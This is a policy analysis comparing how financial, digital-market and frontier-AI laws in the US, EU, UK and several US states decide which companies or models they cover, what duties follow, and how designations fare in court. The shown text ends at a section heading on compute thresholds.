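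Unlike a German designation, an American one brings duties. The Federal Reserve has to set requirements for capital, liquidity and risk management, cap the company's exposure to any single counterparty, and demand a plan for winding the company up if it fails. The council decides which companies are covered, and the Federal Reserve, which has the expert staff, decides what they must do.

This division of labour produced rules slowly. The Federal Reserve had set no specific standards for MetLife when the council designated it. It issued special rules for GE Capital, the lending arm of General Electric, in July 2015, two years after the company's designation and less than a year before the council lifted it.

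### How the council designated MetLife

The council designated AIG and GE Capital in July 2013, the insurer Prudential two months later, and MetLife, one of the country's largest life insurers, in December 2014.

The council followed guidance it had published in 2012, first applying numerical thresholds to a large group of companies and then looking more closely at those that stood out. MetLife first learned of this work on 16 July 2013, when the council notified it that an in-depth evaluation had begun. Over the following year, MetLife met the council's staff 12 times and submitted more than 21,000 pages. The council proposed a designation in September 2014, held a hearing in November, and voted 9 to 1 in favour on 18 December. Its explanation ran to 341 pages, according to its appeal brief (FSOC 2016). The evaluation took seventeen months from notice to decision, slightly longer than the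 average designation in Germany.

The council thought distress at MetLife could spread by causing losses for its lenders and trading partners, or by forcing it to sell assets so quickly that prices fell for everyone else who held them. It also concluded that existing insurance regulators could not prevent either outcome, and that MetLife's many internal agreements would make it slow to wind up.

### Why the court annulled the designation

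MetLife sued, and the court could consider only whether the decision was "arbitrary and capricious", a lenient test under which judges may not replace an agency's judgement with their own. Collyer, a federal judge in Washington, still annulled the designation on 30 March 2016.

Even the numerical part of the test led to a dispute about what to count. MetLife, which had more than 30% of its assets abroad, argued that it was not eligible because foreign insurance did not count as a financial activity under the statute. That would have put it below the 85% mark. The council pointed out that MetLife had told the Federal Reserve the opposite in 2000, when it wanted a different legal status. The judge rejected MetLife's argument.

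The council lost on the likelihood of distress because it had departed from its 2012 guidance without explaining why. In that guidance, it had sorted the statutory factors into six categories and explained that three of them, including borrowing and existing regulation, served to assess how vulnerable a company was. In MetLife's case, the council used all six only to estimate what would happen if the company got into trouble, and made no finding about how likely that trouble was. An agency may change its policy if it acknowledges the change and gives reasons, but the council's lawyers insisted that nothing had changed and so gave the judge no reasons to review.

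Collyer also found that the council had not applied its own definition of a threat, which required "significant damage on the broader economy". It had added up other parties' exposures to MetLife without estimating their losses. It noted that holders of $30.6 billion in securities backed by MetLife "could sustain losses", but never estimated how large those losses would be or how markets would react. It also refused to deduct $48.7 billion in collateral, reasoning that creditors would depress prices by selling it. She wrote that "a summary of exposures and assets is not a prediction". She added that an analysis of MetLife's connections alone would have fitted the statute's alternative test, which concerns a company's size and interconnectedness, but the council had not relied on that test.

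Her other ground was that the council had refused to consider what designation would cost MetLife because the statute did not mention cost. MetLife expected costs in the billions, which it said would weaken it and force it to raise prices and leave some markets. Collyer relied on a 2015 Supreme Court decision against the Environmental Protection Agency, which had ignored compliance costs of some $9.6 billion a year when it decided to regulate power plants. The council replied that nobody could calculate MetLife's costs until the Federal Reserve had written its rules. Collyer answered that the council had called costs irrelevant rather than postponing the question.

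Collyer's ruling on likelihood is narrower than its reputation. The council had promised in its guidance to estimate how likely a company was to fall into distress, and it could have openly withdrawn that promise. Collyer did not hold that the Dodd-Frank Act requires such an estimate. Her ruling on cost has wider implications, because it rests on the wording of the statute, and other statutes use similar words.

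The government appealed, as Insurance Journal's *Judge Calls FSOC Review of MetLife ‘Fatally Flawed;’ Government Vows Appeal* (2016) had reported it would. The Constitutional Accountability Center (2017), a legal advocacy group, filed a brief supporting the government. It argued that Congress had told the council to consider whether distress at a company could threaten the economy, not how likely that distress was. It also argued that the council was right not to consider the costs to MetLife, which were not among the statutory factors. AIG's history supports the point about likelihood. Credit rating agencies still gave AIG one of their highest grades in 2007, so an assessment of its likelihood of failure would probably have cleared the firm Congress had in mind. MetLife's counterargument is that a test based only on consequences would cover almost any company large enough, however well it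 managed its risks.

No higher court ruled on the dispute. The government lost interest in the case after the administration changed in 2017, and in January 2018 it agreed with MetLife to end the appeal.

### The end of the designations

The council released GE Capital in June 2016, after the company sold most of its lending operations, halved its assets and relied less on short-term funding. This is the best evidence that designation can reduce risk, although General Electric also had commercial reasons to shrink a business that investors valued poorly. The council released AIG in September 2017 and Prudential in October 2018. Both were still very large insurers, but the council had new members, who judged their risks differently. American Banker's *FSOC guidance sets 'very high' bar for nonbank designation* notes that the council has not designated a firm in more than a decade.

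The council has also rewritten its guidance with almost every change of administration. In 2019 it committed to estimating the likelihood of distress, weighing costs against benefits, and designating a company only if regulating the risky activity across the industry would not be enough. It dropped all three commitments in 2023. In March 2026 it proposed restoring them and defining a threat as something that could cause "severe" damage to the economy. Under the proposal, a company would also learn during its evaluation how it could avoid designation, and the council generally expects the risks it identifies to be dealt with within 180 days. Sullivan & Cromwell (2026) point out that the council would also, for the first time, treat obstacles to economic growth as a possible source of financial risk. The council was still working on the final version in July 2026, according to its meeting summary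 (FSOC, 2026).

Whether supervision saves more than it costs can depend on the estimated chance of failure. Suppose an insurer's failure would cost the economy $2 trillion, and closer supervision would halve the chance of failure at a cost of $1.5 billion a year. If the chance of failure is one in a thousand each year, the expected loss is $2 billion and supervision saves $1 billion, less than it costs. If the chance is one in two hundred, the expected loss is $10 billion and supervision saves $5 billion, more than it costs. A regulator would have to tell these two probabilities apart to know whether it may designate the company.

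The council can assess insurers using share prices, accounting data and the history of failed firms, but nobody has a comparable record for AI catastrophes. A regulator required to prove how likely a model is to help someone build a biological weapon would have to rely on laboratory tests and expert opinion, and a company could contest both. Under its own proposal, the council would no longer have to show that distress is reasonably likely, and it could use qualitative factors where it cannot calculate a probability. A legislature could go further and state in the law whether likelihood matters and when the authority must consider costs. In the German procedure, the authority considers proportionality in the second decision, when it knows which practice it wants to prohibit, whereas the American council had to defend a designation before anyone had specified its consequences.

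The council's wide discretion also made its designations easier to undo. AIG needed only enough votes on the council to be released, but the council cannot vote to release a large bank from the stricter supervision that its size triggers by law. Congress can still change a statutory threshold under political pressure, and it raised this one fivefold in 2018, but doing so required legislation.

### The Digital Markets Act

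The EU's Digital Markets Act uses numbers to spare the authority much of this work. Kirkwood (2026), in *AWS and Azure Face Scrutiny as EU Extends DMA Oversight to Cloud*, sets out the thresholds. The law presumes that a company is a gatekeeper if it provides one of the listed services, such as an app store or social network, and meets these conditions:

- annual turnover of at least €7.5 billion in the EU in each of the last three financial years, or an average market value of at least €75 billion in the last one
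- at least 45 million monthly end users and 10,000 yearly business users in the EU
- user numbers at that level in each of the last three years

A company that meets the thresholds in the EU's Digital Markets Act has two months to notify the European Commission, which then has 45 working days to decide whether to designate it. The company can argue that it should not be designated even though it meets the thresholds. In the first round of decisions, in September 2023, the Commission accepted that Gmail, Microsoft's Outlook.com and Samsung's web browser exceeded the thresholds but were not important gateways to customers.

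ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok, failed to rebut the presumption and went to court. The company argued that its market value came mostly from its business in China, that TikTok was a challenger to Meta and Google, and that many TikTok users also used rival networks. The EU's General Court dismissed the case in July 2024, eight months after ByteDance filed it. The judges considered the company's worldwide value a sign of its financial strength and noted that TikTok had grown within a few years to about half the size of Facebook or Instagram in the EU. They found some mistakes in the Commission's reasoning, but none that affected the result.

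The presumption explains much of the difference from MetLife's case. Because ByteDance met the numerical thresholds, the Commission did not have to predict how TikTok might harm anyone, and ByteDance had to provide evidence strong enough to cast doubt on the presumption. The American council used numerical thresholds only to select companies for study, and in a formal decision it had to make the full case that a company posed a threat.

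Numerical thresholds worked less well for cloud computing, the rental of computing power and software over the internet. Amazon Web Services (AWS) and Microsoft Azure have about 28% and 21% of the world market, but neither reached them. Kirkwood cites a Bloomberg report that the providers mostly contract with companies, which makes individual users hard to count. A hospital may run its whole patient database on Azure and count as a single customer.

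The European Commission can designate a company after a market investigation, using open criteria much like the German ones, including size, network effects, the difficulty of switching and vertical integration. It opened investigations into AWS and Azure on 18 November 2025. In June 2026 it announced its preliminary view that both services should be designated (European Commission, *Commission reaches preliminary position that Amazon's and Microsoft's market leading cloud services*, 2026). Its reasons included the companies' AI tools and partnerships, which it considered decisive for many customers choosing a cloud provider.

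The European Commission finalised its decision to designate Amazon's and Microsoft's cloud services under the Digital Markets Act on 8 December 2026 (European Commission, *Commission designates Amazon's and Microsoft's cloud services under the Digital Markets Act*, 2026). The two companies now have six months to make their cloud businesses comply with the Act. *Amazon and Microsoft ordered to comply with EU's Big Tech gatekeeper rules* (Foo, 2026) reports that Amazon will challenge the decision in court and that Microsoft objects to the omission of Google Cloud, which Microsoft says is growing in power.

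The two investigations took almost thirteen months, compared with 45 working days under the presumption and an average of just under fifteen months for a German designation. Weighing open criteria seems to take any authority about a year. In the cloud decisions, open criteria covered a service that fixed numbers had missed, and the German record has no such case. This matters for AI because some frontier developers, such as Anthropic, sell mainly to businesses, as cloud providers do.

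The duties suit cloud computing less well than the designation does. Some apply directly, such as the rule that customers must be able to move their data to another provider. But Kirkwood observes that EU lawmakers wrote few of the others with cloud computing in mind, and the Commission is still investigating whether the law suits the sector. An authority can apply open criteria to a new kind of company more easily than it can adapt a list of duties.

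### ChatGPT under the Digital Services Act

The Digital Services Act, the EU's law on illegal content and other harms online, has a simpler test. Platforms and search engines with at least 45 million average monthly users in the EU come under stricter rules once the Commission designates them. The companies must publish their user numbers at least every six months. The Commission designated the first 19 services in April 2023, and the total had reached 28 by the end of August 2026.

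The online fashion retailer Zalando challenged its designation. It had reported more than 83 million users, but argued that the law covered only the part of its shop where other companies sell their goods, which it estimated reached about 30 million people. The General Court dismissed the case in September 2025. Zalando could not show which of its visitors had seen other sellers' offers and which had not, so the Commission was entitled to count them all. Two months later the same court rejected Amazon's argument that the stricter rules violated its fundamental rights, including the freedom to conduct a business. In both cases the court accepted a rough measure of size as a reason for extra duties, without requiring the Commission to show that the company was dangerous.

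Designation can still be slow when the test is a single number. According to Verfassungsblog's *Searching for Answers* (2026), OpenAI disclosed in October 2025 that ChatGPT's search feature averaged 120.4 million monthly users in the EU. This was far above the threshold, but nobody had settled whether ChatGPT was a search engine, since it composes answers instead of returning a list of links. Agence Europe's *ChatGPT could soon be designated as a ‘Very Large Online Platform’* (2026) reported in February that the Commission hoped to finish by the end of March. The Commission designated the service on 31 August, about ten months after the disclosure. By then OpenAI was reporting 159.1 million users.

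The legal definition of a search engine covers services that let people search, in principle, all websites and that return results "in any format", according to Pinsent Masons' *ChatGPT designated as ‘very large online search engine’ in the EU*. The Commission reasoned that ChatGPT meets this definition as a "hybrid service" because it answers users' questions partly by searching the web. It was the first AI chatbot in this class (Hajdari, 2026, *EU places ChatGPT, Reddit and Roblox under strictest digital safety rules*). The law firm Slaughter and May (2026) thinks the decision suggests that a service's reach and risk now matter more than its business model. That may be so, but the Commission still had to fit ChatGPT into a category from 2022, and without web search ChatGPT would not have qualified as a search engine, even with 159 million users.

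OpenAI has four months from notification, until around the turn of the year, to comply. It must then assess the systemic risks that arise from ChatGPT's design and use at least once a year, and before introducing any function likely to have a critical effect on them. The law names illegal content, harm to minors and to users' physical and mental health, and threats to fundamental rights, elections and public security. OpenAI must also reduce the risks it finds, pay for an independent audit every year, set up a compliance department separate from its operations, and give regulators and approved researchers access to data. Burges Salmon's *When a Chatbot Becomes a Search Engine* adds that fines can reach 6% of worldwide annual turnover, and that these duties do not correspond exactly to those in the AI Act.

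This is the nearest thing in force to a safety designation of a frontier developer, since it combines a risk assessment before release with an outside audit and a supervisor that can impose fines. However, it applies to ChatGPT as a service, so a model that OpenAI uses only inside the company could never reach the threshold of 45 million monthly users. A developer that sells mostly to businesses might also stay below it, however capable its models become. Help with weapons could fall under public security in the law's list of risks, but the law gives no test for such abilities, so much will depend on what OpenAI chooses to examine and what its auditors accept.

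The shopping platform Temu gives an idea of how quickly the Commission can enforce a duty to assess risk. The Commission designated Temu in May 2024, opened proceedings that October, published preliminary findings in July 2025, and in May 2026 fined the company €200 million for failing to properly assess the risks from illegal products (PPC Land, 2026). The fine came two years after designation, although the duty had applied for all but the first four months. A frontier developer can release several generations of models in that time.

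Leaving the regime is easy by comparison. When the adult video site Stripchat fell below the threshold, the Commission ended its designation, and the extra duties lapsed four months later. This makes sense for a website, because fewer visitors mean less potential harm. But an AI model does not become less dangerous when its users move to a competitor, so automatic exit would suit a safety regime only if the threshold measured danger more directly.

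### Strategic market status in the United Kingdom

The British system is the closest to the German one. Under the Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act 2024, the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) can give a company "strategic market status" for a particular digital activity, and then impose conduct requirements in separate decisions. The company must have a turnover above £25 billion worldwide or £1 billion in Britain. The CMA must also find that the company has substantial and entrenched market power and a position of strategic significance, for instance because many other businesses rely on the activity. The CMA must assess market power over at least the next five years, and it normally has nine months to decide. A designation lasts five years.

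The CMA opened its case on Google's search business on 14 January 2025 and designated the company on 10 October, just inside the time limit. More than 90% of general searches in the UK take place on Google, and the company's main problem was showing that this would change soon. AI assistants such as ChatGPT were the obvious candidates to change it. The CMA took them seriously as competitors but did not expect them to remove Google's market power within five years.

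It then had to decide which of Google's AI products belonged to the designated activity. It included AI Overviews, the generated summaries above the search results, and AI Mode, which lets people search through a conversation. It left out the Gemini assistant, which, like AI Mode, answers questions in conversation and runs on Gemini models, but said it would keep this under review.

The EU reached a different result with ChatGPT because it applied a different test. The Commission had to decide whether the service searches the web and has enough users, while the CMA had to decide whether a product was part of the business in which Google already had entrenched power. Neither test depends on what the underlying model can do. A safety regulator that designated products by category would face the same boundary disputes each time a developer put a model into a new product, which is a good reason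 to designate the developer or the model instead.

In January 2026 the CMA proposed its first requirements for Google, including one that would let publishers keep their content out of AI Overviews.

| Regime | Criteria | What the authority has to show | Time to designate | Result in court |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US financial council | 85% financial business, then ten open factors | Distress at the company could threaten the US financial system | 17 months from notice (MetLife) | MetLife's designation annulled in 2016; appeal dropped |
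| Digital Markets Act, by numbers | Turnover or market value, and users | Thresholds met and no convincing rebuttal | 45 working days after notification | ByteDance's challenge dismissed in 2024 |
| Digital Markets Act, by investigation | Open criteria such as size and switching costs | Important gateway with a lasting position | Almost 13 months (cloud services) | Amazon plans to sue |
| Digital Services Act | 45 million monthly EU users | User numbers and the type of service | About 10 months after disclosure (ChatGPT) | Zalando's and Amazon's challenges dismissed in 2025 |
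| UK strategic market status | Turnover, market power, strategic significance | Entrenched power, looking at least five years ahead | 9 months (Google search) | No judgment on the Google designation |

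## Whom do AI laws cover, and what triggers their duties?

Laws written specifically for frontier AI all start with a compute threshold. The EU's AI Act comes closest to the designation regimes for digital platforms, because it also lets the European Commission designate models below the threshold. California, New York and Illinois use revenue to decide which developers have heavier duties. The US Congress has not yet passed such a law, but a July 2026 bill would classify developers by both revenue and spending on AI.

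### The European presumption

The AI Act applies its strictest rules for models only to "general-purpose AI models with systemic risk". A general-purpose model can do many different tasks and be built into many products. Under Article 51, it carries systemic risk if its capabilities match or exceed those of the most advanced models.

That comparison is hard to make in the middle of a training run, so the Act presumes that a model has such capabilities if its provider has used more than 10^25 FLOP to train it. The count is cumulative. A company that uses 8 × 10^24 FLOP in the first large run and another 3 × 10^24 to improve the model before release has used 1.1 × 10^25 in total, which exceeds the threshold.

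The provider must then notify the Commission without delay, and no later than two weeks after the model passes the threshold or the provider learns that it will, which may be before training starts. Even without a notification, the Commission can classify a model that it discovers by other means.

Along with its notification, the provider may argue that its model is an exception and poses no systemic risk. If a training run went badly, for example, the provider could submit test results showing that the model does worse than much cheaper ones, and the Commission would decide whether those results outweigh the compute figure. Kodama and Chen (2026) write in *Frontier AI safety regulations*, a guide by the evaluation group METR for laboratory staff, that in practice the safety requirements apply to every company above the compute threshold unless the Commission's AI Office gives it a waiver.

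### Designating a model below the line

The Commission can also designate a model that its provider trained with less than 10^25 FLOP. It may act on its own initiative or after an alert from a scientific panel of independent experts. It must find that the model's capabilities or impact are equivalent to those of the most advanced models, and Annex XIII of the Act lists what it has to consider:

- the number of parameters, the values that training adjusts
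- the quality or size of the training data
- the training compute, or the cost, time or energy that training took
- the kinds of input and output the model handles, such as text and images
- test results, including how autonomously the model works and which tools it can use
- its reach in the EU market, which the Act presumes to be high once at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU have access
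- the number of registered end users

This is already a designation regime, but for models instead of firms. Its structure resembles the Digital Markets Act's. Like Germany's five factors, the criteria in Annex XIII have no fixed weights. They include user numbers, so the Commission can take account of a model that is widely used but less capable than its best rivals. A powerful hacking model that a developer shares with forty selected companies would have few users, so the Commission would have to rely on test results.

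A German designation covers a whole company, whereas one under the AI Act covers a single model. So if the developer replaces that model with a cheaper and better one that also stays below 10^25 FLOP, the Commission has to examine the successor separately. However, the Act's duties follow directly from designation, without a second decision about particular conduct. A provider can ask for a reassessment after six months if it has new reasons, and the Commission must publish a list of the models it classifies as carrying systemic risk.

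It is unclear whether the Commission has used its power to designate models below the compute threshold. Kodama and Chen, writing in January 2026, mention only the threshold and the waiver. The Commission designated ChatGPT in August 2026, but under the Digital Services Act. It has been able to enforce the rules on models only since that month, so there has been little time to see whether the open criteria are useful.

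It can also raise or lower the 10^25 figure through a delegated act, a kind of regulation that the European Parliament or the member states can block. The Act lists better algorithms and more efficient hardware as reasons for a change.

### What a European classification requires

Article 55 sets fairly general duties, such as testing models and protecting them against theft. The Code of Practice, which the Commission treats as a way to comply with them, gives the details. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI have signed its safety and security chapter. Meta has not, so it has to show by other means that it complies and can expect more requests for information from the AI Office.

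A signatory has to use independent outside evaluators for each new frontier model, unless the model is similarly safe to, or safer than, one it has already assessed. The Code recommends giving evaluators at least twenty working days with the model before release. They may also need a version without safeguards, because testing a model that refuses dangerous requests reveals little about what it could do if someone removed the refusals. Security measures have to withstand insiders and non-state outside attackers, and the Code counts a model that tries to copy itself out of the company's systems as an insider.

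The deadline for reporting a serious incident depends on the harm. A company has two days if the incident seriously disrupts critical infrastructure, five for a serious security breach such as the theft of model weights, ten for a death and fifteen for other serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment.

In a dispute, the Commission makes the initial decision on whether a model carries systemic risk, whether its provider has complied, and how large a fine should be, up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A company can challenge these decisions in the EU courts, which may cancel, reduce or increase a fine. A provider that disagrees with its classification therefore has a specific decision to challenge, as ByteDance and Zalando had, while the American state laws offer nothing comparable.

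### California's two tiers

California's SB 53, reprinted in full in the AGORA database entry *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), has applied since 1 January 2026. It defines a "frontier developer" as anyone who has trained, or started to train, a general-purpose model with more than 10^26 operations, ten times the European figure. As in the EU, later training counts towards the total.

The company must itself have used that much computing power or intend to use it. On the most natural reading, the law does not cover a start-up that downloads someone else's very large model and adapts it with a little extra training. Because intent is enough, a developer can be covered from the first day of a training run. The definition has no end date, so a company that has trained one such model remains a frontier developer even if it never trains another.

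The heavier duties apply to a "large frontier developer", defined as one with gross revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year. Affiliates' revenue counts, so a laboratory inside a high-revenue group qualifies even if it sells nothing itself. A company can leave this tier after a year of lower revenue.

Every frontier developer must publish a short report when it releases a new frontier model, covering, for example, the model's intended uses and the languages it supports. It must also report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services. It must not make materially false statements about catastrophic risk or punish employees responsible for safety who disclose a serious danger to the authorities.

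A large frontier developer must also write, publish and follow a safety framework covering ten subjects, including how the company recognises dangerous capabilities, protects unreleased model weights and handles risks from models that it uses only internally. Its release reports must summarise its risk assessments. Every three months, it must also send the state a confidential summary of any assessment of the danger from internal use. California's rules reach further than the EU's in one respect, because training a model triggers the duties even if the company never puts it on the market.

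All of this concerns "catastrophic risk", which the statute defines narrowly. A single incident must threaten to kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or to cause more than $1 billion in property damage. The model must also contribute by giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, by carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or by escaping the control of its developer or user.

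SB 53's definition of a reportable incident is narrower still. Unauthorised access to model weights and loss of control over a model count only if they lead to death or bodily injury. If thieves copied a frontier model's weights and nobody had yet come to harm, a signatory of the European Code would have five days to report it. Under SB 53, the developer would not have to report the theft itself, though a warning is probably most useful before anyone has used the stolen model.

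### How binding is a self-written framework?

A company that breaks its own framework can face a penalty of up to $1 million per violation. AEI considers mandatory transparency the right starting point because the technology changes faster than detailed rules can. It makes voluntary promises enforceable and lets companies improve their methods without waiting for the legislature. But the company chooses what to promise. A framework that commits a developer to "appropriate" tests is much harder to break than one that names the tests and the results that would stop a release. A cautious legal department therefore has reason to prefer vague language.

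The penalty is also small, since $1 million is 0.2% of the lowest annual revenue that puts a company in the upper tier. The penalty clause covers only large frontier developers. A company that has trained a model with 2 × 10^26 operations but earned $400 million last year must report incidents, but the statute provides no civil penalty if it doesn't. Its employees can still sue over retaliation, and other state laws may apply.

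Only California's Attorney General can seek these penalties, and a court decides whether to impose them. No authority determines in advance which developers the law covers, so each company must assess for itself whether it is covered. A dispute about whether a company had used 9 × 10^25 or 1.1 × 10^26 operations would reach a judge only if the Attorney General sued.

The legislature expected its definitions to become outdated. The statute notes that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, may one day pose significant catastrophic risk. By 1 January 2027, and every year after, the state's Department of Technology must recommend whether to update the definitions of a frontier model and of both kinds of developer. It must consider whether a company can tell before training that the law will apply, how complicated the test is, and whether outsiders can check the answer.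 These are sensible standards for any trigger, but the department can only make recommendations, and changing the numerical threshold takes a new law.

### New York and Illinois

New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025. The original version combined the 10^26 figure with a requirement that the computing power for training cost more than $100 million, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026). The governor signed it that December after negotiating changes, and signed the amended text on 27 March 2026, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The final version, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, drops the cost test and uses California's two triggers.

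The New York State Senate's amended *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* differs from SB 53 mainly in enforcement. It gives developers 72 hours to report a critical safety incident, while California gives them fifteen days. Both states require a company to alert an appropriate authority within 24 hours if people are in imminent danger. In New York, repeated violations can cost up to $3 million each. New York's law covers only models developed, deployed or operated at least partly in the state, and it exempts academic research at the state's accredited universities.

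New York also addresses the problem of companies quietly deciding that the law does not apply to them. A large frontier developer may not develop or operate a frontier model in the state without a current disclosure statement on file with a new office in the Department of Financial Services. The statement names the company's owners and contact persons, and the developers share the office's running costs. This is close to registration but is not designation, because the company still decides whether it has to file. However, the office would easily notice if a well-known developer had no statement on file.

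Illinois became the third state with such a law on 6 July 2026, when its governor signed the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*. The act has the same triggers, the 72-hour deadline, the higher penalty for repeated violations and California's protection for whistleblowers. It also requires large developers to file a disclosure statement from 1 January 2027, and the state's emergency management agency must publish a list of those that have filed. The penalty for not filing is $1,000 a day. Of the three states, only Illinois requires an outside audit.

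From 2028, a large developer must hire an independent auditor every year. Neither may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee may not depend on the result. The auditor can see the unredacted documents but checks only whether the developer complied with the statute's section on frameworks and transparency, not whether the framework would prevent a catastrophe. DLA Piper's *The Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (2026) adds that no state body has an explicit right to see the unredacted report, so officials will depend on what the developer chooses to leave in. The firm mentions the 2028 start date only for audits, but the statute sets the same date for the framework itself.

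The small differences between the three laws matter less because most of these documents are public. A regulator in Texas or a customer in Germany can read a framework that a company publishes for California. DLA Piper sees an emerging national standard, and CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* describes a growing consensus on published safety frameworks. However, none of the three definitions lets an official extend the law to a dangerous developer that stays below 10^26 operations.

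### The FRONTIER Act of July 2026

On 23 July 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced a federal bill with four co-sponsors from both parties. *Congress moves at tech pace*, a post on the forum LessWrong, traces the bill to the Great American AI Act, a 269-page discussion draft released seven weeks earlier. *The FRONTIER Act Explained* (Restrepo, 2026) gives the bill's number as H.R. 9925.

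The draft had used California's measure of size, more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year, as ArcaMax reported. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) keeps 10^26 operations as the entry condition but adds two tiers based on the preceding 36 months:

- A large frontier developer had more than $50 million in revenue and spent at least $1 billion on AI development.
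- A very large frontier developer had more than $5 billion in revenue and spent at least $10 billion.

A company has to meet both conditions of a tier, and the calculation is redone on the first day of each month. The spending test changes the result for young companies. A developer that earned $20 million a year for three years while spending $1.5 billion on AI would be large under the federal bill but not in California. A company with $600 million in annual revenue that spent $900 million on AI over three years would be large only in California. Spending on security and safety testing also counts towards the total. The definition of affiliates may contain a drafting error, because read literally it includes a parent company only if the parent controls the laboratory through an intermediary.

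The regulator would be a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, who could raise the thresholds but never lower them. This limit is hard to reconcile with the bill's instruction to set each threshold at the level that best captures the models and developers that present catastrophic risk, taking into account advances in algorithms and hardware. If better algorithms allowed a company to train a dangerous model with 5 × 10^25 operations, the logical response would be to lower the threshold, but only Congress could do so. The drafters may have wanted to assure small companies that no official could extend the law to them, but the limit also prevents the Under Secretary from responding when dangerous models become less costly to train.

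### What each federal tier would have to do

All frontier developers would have to publish a report with each new model and notify the Under Secretary of critical safety incidents within 72 hours. More incidents would count than under the state laws, since the theft of model weights or the loss of control over a model would qualify even if nobody was hurt. Violations could cost $1 million for each day they continued, and unlike in the states, this penalty would apply to the smaller developers too.

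Large developers would also need a safety framework, a yearly compliance audit and a registration with the Under Secretary, who would publish the list.

Very large developers would also be checked by an "independent verification organization", a government-licensed private assessor. The assessor would judge whether the company's framework, governance and safeguards are adequate, which goes beyond the compliance audit in Illinois. It would report to the Under Secretary and the developer at least every six months, and within seven days if new information overturned an earlier favourable finding. The developer would have fourteen days to respond to each regular report with planned corrections, and the assessor would then have seven days to judge whether they are adequate.

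The bill treats safeguards as acceptable if they ensure that a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, given the likelihood and size of each. Private assessors would thus need to make the kind of estimate that the American financial council failed to make for MetLife. The bill also protects assessors from almost all lawsuits over catastrophes involving models they reviewed. This should make it easier to find firms willing to do the work, but it also removes a reason to do it carefully. The bill relies instead on the threat of losing the licence, which the Under Secretary must revoke if a model's safeguards prove inadequate and the assessor had not pointed out the problem.

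### Emergency orders and the courts

The July text would also give the Secretary of Commerce a power similar to the second stage of the German procedure. The Secretary could suspend or restrict the development, release or internal use of a frontier model that presents an "imminent catastrophic risk". The order would have to name the developer and the model, describe the dangerous circumstances, and state the conditions for lifting it.

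Before issuing a provisional order, the Secretary would normally notify the developer and give it a chance to fix the problem, but could skip this step if the danger was too urgent. The order could last up to 45 days. Within the first ten days, the developer could request a hearing inside the department, which would have to decide within 30 days and prove that adequate evidence supports the order. A final order would last 90 days, and the Secretary could renew it only after a new finding.

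Courts would play a smaller part than in Germany. Apart from constitutional claims, nobody could challenge a provisional order in court until a final order had replaced it. A federal court in Washington would then review the final order under the "arbitrary and capricious" test, under which MetLife won in 2016. A company could lose a month and a half of sales to an order that lapsed before any ordinary court case was possible. The drafters presumably accepted this because a catastrophe could happen during the weeks a judge might need to understand the evidence. ARI's proposed 72-hour limit puts the risk of delay on the government instead.

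The Secretary's procedure would also be the only way for any part of the government, including the president, to restrict a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. Officials who wanted to restrict a model on those grounds, as they did through export controls in June 2026, would have to give written reasons and accept a time limit.

The bill's limits on state law were more controversial. It would have stopped states from imposing new duties on AI developers concerning risk transparency, outside audits and incident reports, which make up most of the three state laws. State attorneys general could still have enforced the federal rules. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI, a safety group, praised the earlier draft's attention to catastrophic risk but argued that a national standard should protect people at least as much as the state laws it replaces. Supporters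 of a single standard can point to the cost of following several sets of rules, but this argument is weaker while the states' rules are almost identical.

### The proposals of December 2026

Hashim, Irwin and Ford compare the three main proposals before Congress as of early December. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of advanced models and allow the government to block dangerous ones. None would override stronger state laws, so Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act drops the most disputed part of the July text. The revised bill still sets no binding federal safety standards.

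The main duty in the MONITOR Act, from Senator Adam Schiff of California, is to get approval before releasing an advanced model. *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands* (Schiff, 2026) had called in September for a law requiring independent monitors inside all AI companies. Under the emergency-order provision in the July text, by contrast, a developer could release a model without approval unless the Secretary found an imminent danger. The definition of an advanced model would therefore matter more in the MONITOR Act than it does in a transparency law such as SB 53, because a developer that wrongly concluded it wasn't covered would have released a model illegally rather than failed to file documents with the state.

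The SAFE AI Act is still a discussion draft, with one Republican supporter. It would station government evaluators inside the companies and set rules on liability and on the growth of capabilities. Most of its measures would start only after 18 months.

For the laws already enacted and the July text of the FRONTIER Act, the coverage rules and duties compare as follows:

| Law | Who it covers | Main duties | Deadline for incident reports | Who decides disputes |
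|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Models above 10^25 FLOP unless the provider rebuts the presumption; others if the Commission designates them | Test models, reduce risks, protect weights | 2 to 15 days under the Code of Practice | The Commission, then the EU courts |
| California, SB 53 | Developers above 10^26 operations; upper tier above $500 million in yearly revenue | Release reports; upper tier: safety framework and summaries of internal risk | 15 days | Courts, if the Attorney General sues |
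| New York, RAISE Act (from 2027) | As in California, for models with a link to the state | As in California, plus a disclosure statement | 72 hours | Courts; a state office for missing statements |
| Illinois, Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act (from 2027, partly 2028) | As in California | As in New York, plus a yearly compliance audit | 72 hours | Courts; a state agency for missing statements |
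| FRONTIER Act, July 2026 text (bill) | Developers above 10^26 operations; over 36 months, upper tiers above $50 million in revenue with at least $1 billion in AI spending, and above $5 billion with at least $10 billion | Release reports; upper tiers: framework, audit and registration; top tier: licensed assessors | 72 hours | Courts; the Commerce Secretary for emergency orders, then a federal court in Washington |

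## Do compute thresholds pick out the developers that matter?

A compute threshold works well when the developers of the most capable models also use the most computation to train them. That was broadly true when legislators first chose 10^25 and 10^26 operations. But in December 2026, Anthropic disclosed that it had used fewer than 10^26 operations to train most of the Claude models it released that year, including some that advanced the frontier. A leading developer can therefore build much of its product range below the threshold that California, New York and Illinois have set.

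### The case for compute

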